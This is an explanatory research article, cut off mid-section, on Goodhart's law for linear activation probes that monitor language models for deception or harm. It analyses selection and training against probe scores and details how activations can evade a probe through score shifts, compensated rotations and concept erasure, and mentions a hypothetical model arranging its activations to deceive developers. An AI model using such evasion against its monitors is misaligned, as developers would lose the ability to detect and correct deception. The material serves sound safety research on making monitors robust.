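# Goodhart's law and simple activation probes: what happens when a model is optimized against a low-capacity detector

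## What is a low-capacity probe, and what does it mean to optimize against one?

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from a neural network's internal activity whether some property is present, for example whether a language model is lying or whether a user has asked it for help with a cyberattack. AI developers use probes mainly as monitors. The model computes its internal activity anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes for Google's language model cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

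A developer can also optimize against a probe's score, either by training the model until its deception score falls or by discarding answers that score badly. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop measuring well once someone optimizes it. The law doesn't specify how quickly this happens to a detector as simple as a linear probe, or under what kind of optimization.

### Activations and the residual stream

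A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers also bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can hold facts about the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

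Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an activation from a middle layer can contain information that the model computed much earlier. Many researchers suspect that models encode high-level concepts as directions in this space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If deception has a direction, a detector only needs to measure how far an activation lies along it.

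### How researchers fit a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image-recognition networks. It fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on an early layer misclassified 94% of images and a probe on the last layer misclassified 31%, so the choice of layer matters considerably. Alain and Bengio blocked any training signal from the probes back into the network so that the probes never influenced it. Optimizing against a probe begins when someone gives up that separation and uses the probe's output to decide something about the model or its outputs.

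The recipe has changed little since. A researcher gathers texts with known labels, say honest and deceptive answers, runs each one through the model and records the activation h at a chosen layer. A fitting procedure then looks for a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, such that the score

w·h + b

comes out high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. The product w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. For a toy activation of three numbers, h = (2, 1, −1), with w = (0.5, −1, −2) and b = −1, the score is 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1. The usual procedure, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This problem is convex, which means that the search cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

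A text has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the researcher must also choose how to get one score for the whole text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 3 models, uses only the last token of the answer, on the reasoning that the model has fully committed to honesty or deception by then. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages the score over all the tokens of a prompt. Other probes use the highest score of any token.

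The last step is to turn the numerical score into a yes-or-no decision. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags everything that scores above it.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

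A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and looked for reports to the user that contradicted the record of the agent's actions. They then replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted a linear probe to its activations at layer 27. On 37 runs with an outright false claim and 295 without one, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. But it caught only 7 of the 37 (18.9%) when the threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of runs without a false claim would contain at least one at the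 1% setting, and more than half would at the 5% setting.

Optimization can also change one kind of measure without changing the other. Suppose training lowers the probe's score by the same amount for every text, honest or deceptive. AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but recall at the old threshold can fall to zero. An operator who noticed could fix the monitor by choosing a new threshold. A new threshold would not fix it if training had instead mixed the honest and deceptive texts together along the probe's direction.

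### Capacity

Capacity is how complicated a boundary a detector can draw between the cases it flags and the cases it lets through. A single linear probe can draw only a flat boundary. Its score depends only on how far the activation lies along one direction, w, although the activation may vary in thousands of other directions.

Other detectors can have nonlinear decision boundaries. An MLP probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer. An attention probe learns which tokens in a text to weight most heavily. Several linear probes can together enclose a region with many flat sides if the monitor raises an alarm whenever any of them fires.

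Extra probe capacity may help very little on ordinary text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the best linear probe on the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has a billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.999 on one deception dataset, compared with 1.000 for a two-layer MLP. But nobody had trained that model to lower the probe's score, so these results are little evidence of how the two probes would compare on a model that had been.

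### Three ways to put pressure on a probe score

The most direct way is to make the probe score part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, does this with a version of Llama 3 8B from which its makers had removed the habit of refusing harmful requests. The researchers fitted a harmfulness probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions. At each training step the model wrote new answers, and the loss for each token of an answer was

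max(0, 1 + w·h + b),

which reaches zero once the score is at or below −1, safely on the harmless side. They added a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's output distribution close to that of the original model, so that the model would not lose its other abilities. Because the probe is a simple formula, training can differentiate through it. The derivative of w·h + b with respect to h is just w, so every update carries exact information about which way to move the activations. This is direct gradient pressure. The probe may keep its weights throughout, as a frozen probe, or the researchers may keep refitting it to the model's current activations, which makes it an updated probe.

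Using a probe's score as a reward gives training less information than using the probe's gradient. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The probe score can be part of the reward without any gradient passing through the probe, so training uses which outputs scored higher but not how a change in the activations would change the score. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. When a probe flagged a claim as probably invented, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Another probe scored the retraction or correction, and the reward was that score multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. The probes were attention probes, which have somewhat more capacity than linear probes. The reward probes ran on the activations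 of the original model as it processed the new text, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text.

The third option is to use the probe as a filter, without changing the model's weights. After training, Prasad and colleagues had the model write 32 candidate corrections for a claim and kept the one with the best probe score. The same kind of selection can be applied to training data. *Persona vectors: monitoring and controlling character traits* describes how to flag training samples likely to induce an unwanted trait by measuring how strongly they activate the direction for that trait. A developer could also train several models and release the one with the lowest deception score. The probes that Google runs in Gemini are filters too, but they screen incoming prompts for cyberattacks, so the pressure on them comes from users who reword a request until it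 gets through.

In all these cases, the score can improve either because the behaviour has gone away, as the developer wanted, or because the behaviour remains but the probe no longer detects it, which is evasion. Evasion leaves the developer with the original problem and without a working probe. The post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes this as the main worry of those who want to keep probes out of training altogether, because they hope to use such tools as a held-out test of finished models. The post responds that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it, and that whether internal proxies do worse than others is an empirical question.

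### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed his law in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had a stable relationship to it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure for purposes of control. The popular version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

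In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure that the law covers. They use the word "regulator" for whoever is optimizing. For a probe, the regulator is the developer, the proxy is the probe score, and the goal is a model that does not lie or cause harm.

In **regressional** Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. If a developer picks the one of 32 answers with the lowest deception score, it will tend to be more honest than average but less honest than its score suggests, because part of the low score will be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

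In **extremal** Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. If all the labelled examples scored between −5 and 5 and training drives the model's score to −40, the probe is extrapolating a flat boundary into a part of activation space where it had no data. Manheim and Garrabrant mention simple curves that fit well within the observed range and fail outside it, and a linear probe is about as simple as a fitted model gets.

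In **causal** Goodhart, the regulator changes the proxy by some means other than changing the goal. For example, a probe meant to detect lies might have learned to detect a defensive tone because the lies in its training data happened to have one. Training against that probe could then change the model's tone without making it lie less.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits or corrupts the proxy. An example is a model that wants to deceive its developers and arranges its activations to pass the probe.

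The causal variant of Goodhart's law applies to a probe only if the probe has learned a correlate of its target. If the direction w is part of what produces the lie, moving activations along it should also change the lying. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a learned correlate from reward models, which are trained to score a model's answers. If good answers are often long because they are informative, the reward model may come to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Real detectors seem to fall between these two cases. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines one lie detector by hand and finds that its output depends heavily on whether the answer is true, but also to some extent on spurious correlations. The analysis covers a single example, so it shows that this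 mixture can occur but not how common it is.

The adversarial variant also needs care because "evasion" implies intent, which gradient descent doesn't have. A model may have no aim concerning a frozen probe even when training has shifted its activations so that the probe no longer detects them. In that case, the extremal or causal variant may be a better description.

The variants also differ in how much optimization it takes before they appear. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that regressional Goodhart appears first, roughly followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial. If that is right, a probe that remains reliable when a developer picks the best of 32 answers could still fail under thousands of gradient steps.

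This leaves three questions about linear probes. The first is how far the activations have to move to evade a probe, and what else the model loses when they do. The second is how much the kind of optimization pressure matters, especially how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it, which *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists among the unknowns. The third is whether a detector with more capacity, or a larger number of detectors, makes evasion hard enough that changing the behaviour becomes the easier way to lower the score.

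## What do regressional and extremal Goodhart predict for a probe?

For a linear probe, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict how far the true property should lag behind the score under regressional Goodhart, and when extremal Goodhart should make further optimization useless or harmful. The arithmetic also shows which assumptions these predictions depend on.

### Picking the best of n

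Suppose a developer has n answers and keeps the one that the probe rates as most honest. Let S be the probe's honesty score (the deception score with its sign reversed) and let T be the answer's true honesty, treated as a matter of degree. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

T = r·S + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. The developer selects on S alone, so Z still averages zero in the chosen answer. The chosen answer's expected honesty is therefore

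r · m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. A table from the University of Washington gives m(16) as 1.77. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 at n = 1000. With r = 0.8, the gains in standard deviations are:

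| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 3.89 |

The gap between the columns grows from about a third of a standard deviation to almost one, but selecting for a higher score still raises expected honesty. A developer who knows r can correct for the effect by discounting the score gain by 20%. Returns also diminish quickly. The expected maximum is at most √(2 ln n), a bound discussed in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and going from a thousand answers to a million adds only 1.3 standard deviations of honesty.

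*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the same effect in terms of variance. If the score is the true value plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high score raises both in proportion to their variances. A correlation of 0.8 between the score and the true value means that 64% of the score's variance comes from the true value and 36% from noise. Under this model, the true value always rises with the score, so if it falls in an experiment, something other than independent normal noise must be the cause.

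The correlation depends on how much the candidates differ, as well as on the probe. Suppose a researcher measures r = 0.8 on a varied test set, and the developer then chooses among 16 answers to a single question, whose true honesty has half the standard deviation. If the noise is as large as before, r falls to about 0.55. The expected gain in honesty falls from 1.41 to about 0.49, in units of the test set's standard deviation.

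### Scores where the probe has no data

A linear score has no upper or lower limit, so the probe's output is most extreme far from the examples that the researcher used to fit it. To see what this does, go back to the deception score s and suppose that deceptive texts score N(+2, 1), meaning normally distributed with mean +2 and standard deviation 1, while honest texts score N(−2, 1). This would be an excellent probe, with an AUROC of 0.998. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the log-odds that a text is deceptive are

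[(s + 2)² − (s − 2)²] / 2 = 4s.

At s = −2, the centre of the honest examples, the log-odds are −8, or about 3,000 to 1 in favour of honesty. A researcher with enough labelled texts could check that figure. At s = −10 the log-odds are −40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. But fewer than one honest text in a thousand trillion would score that low, so no labelled dataset could contain a normal honest text with that score. The odds for honesty are higher at −10 than at −2 only because the formula extends the same linear relationship beyond the data.

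The straight line is correct only if both classes have the same spread. Suppose the deceptive scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The AUROC is still 0.987, and at s = −2 the odds still favour honesty by about 50 to 1. At s = −10 they are only 3 to 2, and at slightly lower scores deception becomes more likely than honesty. The true log-odds now follow a quadratic curve that turns back toward deception, which logistic regression on s cannot represent. The probe would rate a text at −10 as safer than any text in its training data, even though that score would be almost no evidence either way.

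Selection would almost never find such a text, because a developer would need around 10¹⁵ honest answers to expect one. Training can move activations there directly if the loss keeps rewarding lower scores. Some losses don't. For example, the loss in the Llama 3 study from Zurich and Tübingen stops rewarding lower scores once the score reaches −1.

### When more selection does harm

Selection can still go wrong at ordinary scores if the bad cases have the wider spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a reward model that picks the best of n answers to problems with checkable solutions. As in the probe example, the scores of correct and wrong answers form two normal distributions. Going from one answer to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half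 the time, which is the same as an AUROC above 0.5. With many answers, the means matter less and less. The best score in a class lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the class mean, so the class with the wider spread eventually produces the winner. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

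In the example above, with means 4 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 8 × 10¹³, far more answers than anyone would sample. If the deceptive class has a standard deviation of 2, n* falls to about 3,000. If the means are also only 2 apart, it falls to about 7, although the AUROC is still 0.81. The formula is a rough approximation, especially for small n, but it shows that a probe can pass the usual test and still be a bad way to choose among a few dozen answers. In the reward models that Yano and colleagues tested, correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance.

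The shape of the error's distribution matters as well as its spread. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They find that what happens to G when someone keeps only the cases with the highest M depends on the tail of ξ, which is how quickly large errors become rare.

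With a normal error, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score usually requires a high G too. More selection keeps helping, although the correlation between M and G among the selected cases slowly shrinks. With an exponential error, each extra unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. If G also has a maximum, then past a certain score a higher M gives no more information about G, so the benefit levels off. With a power-law error, an extreme score is more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderate error combined with a high G. As selection increases, the expected G rises at first, then falls back to the average of unselected cases.

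Safe selection requires a much higher correlation when errors are heavy-tailed than when they are normal. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation, can be counterproductive. At r = 0.9, a developer should keep roughly the top half, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require r = 0.99995. With normal errors, r = 0.8 was enough to choose one answer in a thousand.

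Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give names to the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as selection tightens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative among the top cases, and the goal approaches its maximum | The goal has a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | The measure loses its correlation with the goal among the top cases, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error |
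| Weak | The expected goal stays below a ceiling short of its maximum | Bounded goal with exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" more loosely, for any case where the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Its power-law example therefore counts as strong in the paper but weak in the table.

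The strong case requires the error to depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that such dependence does little damage when goal and error are jointly normal. The goal still rises in proportion to the measure as long as the goal's variance is larger than the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse kind of dependence, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selection drives the goal toward minus infinity because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even normal errors, which lack heavy tails, can push best-of-n selection below random choice if their variance is largest for the worst answers. In one such simulation, selection failed even though the score ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

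### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who train on a reward usually add a KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their construction raises the total probability of outputs with a reward above some high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average reward by about c, because the small probability is multiplied by a very large reward. Such outputs are not extremely rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, so the change adds little KL divergence, and the amount added shrinks to zero as t grows. A model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the original and having no better true quality. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true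 quality, true quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

The theorem shows that such a bad solution exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely move far from the original model than settle on this solution. A bounded reward rules out the problem. For example, a developer could convert each probe score into a probability before using it as a reward. This conversion doesn't change best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

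Kwa and colleagues also measured the reward distributions of two open reward models. On text written by a language model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, were close to normal. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores were close to normal, while the results for Starling were ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but it leaves open whether they are independent of true quality. If they are not, true quality can stop rising with selection even when the noise is normal and averages zero. Suppose scores are noisy for mediocre answers but exact for very good and very bad ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores will nearly all belong to mediocre answers.

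### The overoptimization curves of 2022 and what came later

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models also concern reward models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its judgements. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the score from the original judge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

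d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both values depend on the method. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

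For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is 1.35 at n = 16 and 2.43 at n = 1,000. The expected normal maximum m(n) is about 1.3 times d at both points, so the simple normal model predicts an almost straight line, r × 1.3 × d. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional Goodhart and most of the downward bend to extremal Goodhart, as the answers move outside the proxy's training data.

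Larger proxies had a smaller β, but this trend is a poor guide to how badly a linear probe would do. A probe has only a few thousand weights, but it reads features that a large model has already computed, while a small reward model has to compute everything itself. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, though the two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. KL divergence is therefore a poor common scale for comparing kinds of optimization pressure on a probe. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

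Later work suggests that the rise and fall is not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran reinforcement learning in many small simulated environments with imperfect rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain this geometrically. Total reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the achievable frequencies form a shape with flat faces and corners. Optimization moves along this shape toward the corner that is best for the proxy. When it reaches an edge, it has to turn, and the new direction may improve the proxy while lowering the true reward.

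Kwa and colleagues ask why the true score fell in the 2022 curves if reward models have light-tailed errors and independent light-tailed errors do no harm. They think the errors probably depend on true quality, because optimizing toward high-error answers also activates features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

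*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds that standard best-of-n selection first improves and then declines as n grows, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization in both training and selection. But Gui and colleagues found overoptimization to be rare in a broad test of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of these reward models was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and its accuracy had fallen by about 6 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered accuracy even when choosing between two answers, and the worst of them lost 17 points.

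They also replace the 2022 formulas with an exact one. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at score quantile u, where u = 1 is the top score. The expected quality of the best of n is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ shifts toward the highest percentiles, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th. More selection can therefore reduce quality only if Q decreases somewhere. This result doesn't assume normally distributed errors or independence, so it also applies to a probe.

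### Which assumptions hold for a probe on activations

A linear probe's score is unlimited in principle, but real activations have a limited size, and the score can be no larger than the length of w times the length of h, plus the constant b. The predictions therefore depend on how the score is distributed over texts that the model actually produces. There is some reason to expect light tails, because the score is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and such sums tend to be roughly normal if many of the terms contribute and they are not too strongly related. Averaging over the tokens of a text also tends to bring the distribution closer to normal. The argument fails if a few coordinates dominate the sum, and it is weaker for a probe that uses the highest token score.

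Equal spread is a separate assumption that fitting the probe does not ensure. Deceptive texts might well vary more than honest ones, since there are many ways to deceive. A researcher can check this by comparing the standard deviations of the two groups' scores on labelled texts held back from fitting. To check the tails, Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of bad answers that score above each level. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail bends downward, and a heavy tail flattens out. For a probe that selects for honesty, the relevant tail is the deceptive texts with unusually honest scores.

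Such checks need a lot of data. The result of choosing the best of n depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores, so no sample can guarantee that selection stays safe when n is larger than the sample. For example, we could learn almost nothing about choosing one run in a thousand from the 37 runs with a false claim in *AgentDecept*.

The least plausible assumption is that the probe's error is independent of the truth. A probe that has partly learned a correlate of lying, such as a defensive tone, will make systematic errors on particular kinds of text, and some of those kinds may be more honest than others. The reward-model results don't show how bad this is for probes, because a reward model trained on human preferences may learn different correlates than a probe fitted to labelled lies does.

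All of these results also assume that the relationship between score and truth stays fixed while someone selects or reweights outputs. This holds when a developer filters a finished model's answers, or when the probe scores text using the original model's activations, as in the reward setup that Prasad and colleagues used. In the second case, training may still produce kinds of text that were rare before. Direct gradient pressure breaks the assumption because it changes the activations for the same text. A correlation of 0.8 measured before training then does not guarantee a similar correlation afterwards, even if the tails were light.

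## Is a probe that constrains one direction cheap to evade?

The difficulty of evading a linear probe depends on three things: how far the activations have to move, how much useful computation the model loses when they move, and how hard it is for training to find weights that move them. Distance is the easiest of these to calculate, but it is a poor guide to the other two, so a probe isn't necessarily easy to evade just because it measures only one direction.

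### Distance

Moving an activation h by a vector δ changes its score by w·δ. For a move of a given length, the score changes most when δ points along w, and the change is then the length of the move times ‖w‖, the length of w. The shortest move that brings a score s to zero therefore has length

|s| / ‖w‖.

The toy activation h = (2, 1, −1) scored 1 with w = (0.5, −1, −2). Since ‖w‖ is 2.29, the shortest move that lowers the score to 0 has length 0.44, which is 18% of the length of h. It ends at about (1.90, 1.19, −0.62).

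In a space with many dimensions, evading the probe means moving an activation by a much smaller share of its length. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of about 1, so that its typical length is √4096 = 64. Let w have length 1, put the threshold at zero, and let deceptive texts score N(+2, 1) and honest texts N(−2, 1) as before. The probe catches 97.7% of deceptive texts and wrongly flags 2.3% of honest ones. If training then subtracts 4 units along w from every activation, about 6% of the typical length, deceptive texts score N(−2, 1) and recall falls to 2.3%.

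Honest texts have shifted by the same amount, so the AUROC is still 0.998 and a new threshold of −4 repairs the probe. An operator could notice the shift without labels, because the share of flagged texts drops. If one text in a thousand is deceptive, the probe flags about 2.4% of all texts before the shift, nearly all of them false alarms, and about 0.002% after it.

If only the deceptive scores fell to N(−2, 1), the AUROC would drop to 0.5 and no threshold would help. The model can do something similar without new information, because its activations already separate the two kinds of text along w. A layer that cancels each activation's component along w gives every text the same score.

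### Moving a concept without changing the outputs

The 4-unit shift is small compared with the whole activation, but it is four standard deviations along w. Any later layer that uses this direction would receive inputs far from those it was trained on, which could make the model's answers worse. To avoid this, other weights have to compensate. For example, the layer just before the probe could subtract the 4 units and the layer just after could add them back.

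Rotations show that exact compensation is possible. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that someone can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream without changing its outputs. A rotation multiplies each activation by a matrix Q that preserves lengths and angles, and multiplying by the transposed matrix Qᵀ undoes it. Suppose a layer reads the stream by computing Rh, where R is a weight matrix. If Qh replaces h and RQᵀ replaces R, the layer computes

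RQᵀQh = Rh,

exactly as before. Each matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by Q, so that its output arrives already rotated. The matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token probabilities change in the same way.

Transformers also normalize activations between layers. RMSNorm, a common method, divides an activation by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the activation's numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the argument then fails for arbitrary rotations, because the subtraction treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this problem by first building the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

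The invariance is exact only if all of these weights change together. According to *ARO* (2026), the token embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share the same rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checks this numerically and finds that the results agree to within about 10⁻¹⁴ when the weights are adjusted to compensate for the rotation. Without that adjustment, the rotation changes what the network computes.

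After the rotation, a frozen probe computes w·Qh + b, the same output that a probe with direction Qᵀw would give on the original model. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically leaves a cosine of about 1/64 between w and Qᵀw. In the original activations, the class means are 4 standard deviations apart along w but typically only about 0.06 apart along Qᵀw, so the frozen probe's AUROC will typically be between 0.48 and 0.52. The rotation doesn't change how often the model lies. A researcher with labelled texts could refit the probe and recover all of its accuracy, because the two classes are just as far apart along the new direction Qw.

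A much smaller rotation has the same effect. A quarter turn in the plane of w and one unrelated direction moves a typical activation by about 3.5 units, or 5% of its length, and leaves the probe measuring something unrelated to deception. At an angle θ, the average score of deceptive texts is 2 cos θ, so it falls steadily to zero over the quarter turn. If the other weights change to compensate, the outputs are the same at every angle. A KL penalty doesn't discourage this rotation, because it depends only on the outputs.

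The post *toy model of activation obfuscation* points out that in experiments with fixed probes, the model may have learned only a fixed translation or rotation, which the post counts as a simple kind of obfuscation. Rotations might also arise without any pressure from a probe. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture but different random starting weights learn the same function up to a rotation, and that checkpoints from a single training run do too. The evidence comes from small models, with at most 70 million parameters. If larger models behave similarly, a frozen probe could become less accurate during training that never used its score.

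### What defeats every linear probe

After a shift or rotation, a new linear probe can still read the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studies how to prevent this through concept erasure, which means editing activations to remove a chosen concept. It proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

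A linear predictor's average score over a class is w·μ + b, where μ is the class's average activation. If μ is the same for honest and deceptive texts, the average score is too. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, varying the score around its average never lowers the expected loss, so a predictor that always outputs the average score is at least as good. The proof also shows that if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

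Activations can still distinguish honest from deceptive texts when the averages for the two classes are equal. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is 0 for every honest text and either +3 or −3, equally often, for deceptive texts. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives the activation no weight. But the rule "flag anything more than 1.5 away from zero" separates the classes perfectly. A neural network can compute this rule with two simple units, one that responds to positive values and one to negative values.

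The example also shows a limit of the theorem, which guarantees only that a linear probe fitted by minimizing a convex loss will find nothing. A linear detector with a threshold set by hand at 1.5 would catch half of the deceptive texts and raise no false alarms. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an activation can also rank deceptive texts above honest ones when the two groups have equal averages. If deceptive texts have the value +1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, their average is still 0, but the raw activation ranks them above honest texts with an AUROC of 0.75. The paper adds that the theorem's guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser.

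*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to probes whose score is a polynomial in the activation. Quadratic probes fail only if the classes also have the same average squares and products of coordinates. In the one-dimensional example, the classes' average squares are 0 and 9, so a quadratic probe succeeds.

LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues derive from the theorem, equalizes the class averages with the smallest possible edit. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction along which the class averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, it removes at most one direction. In the 4,096-dimensional example, removing the component along w moves a typical activation by √5 ≈ 2.2 units, or 3.5% of its length. Defeating every linear probe at the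 layer this way moves a typical activation less than shifting all the scores by 4 does.

A trained network can keep using a concept after this kind of erasure. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, a vision model, to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird. They applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 and left all the model's weights trainable. At that layer, the original background probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The two kinds of background had the same average activation but varied along different directions. Within two more layers, the model had converted this pattern back into a form that linear probes could read, so a linear monitor slightly later in the network would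 have caught what one at layer 9 missed.

### What the model loses along with the concept

Erasing a concept can greatly increase a model's prediction error when the model needs that concept. Belrose and colleagues removed all linear information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how well the models predicted text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The figures are prediction errors in bits per byte, so lower is better.

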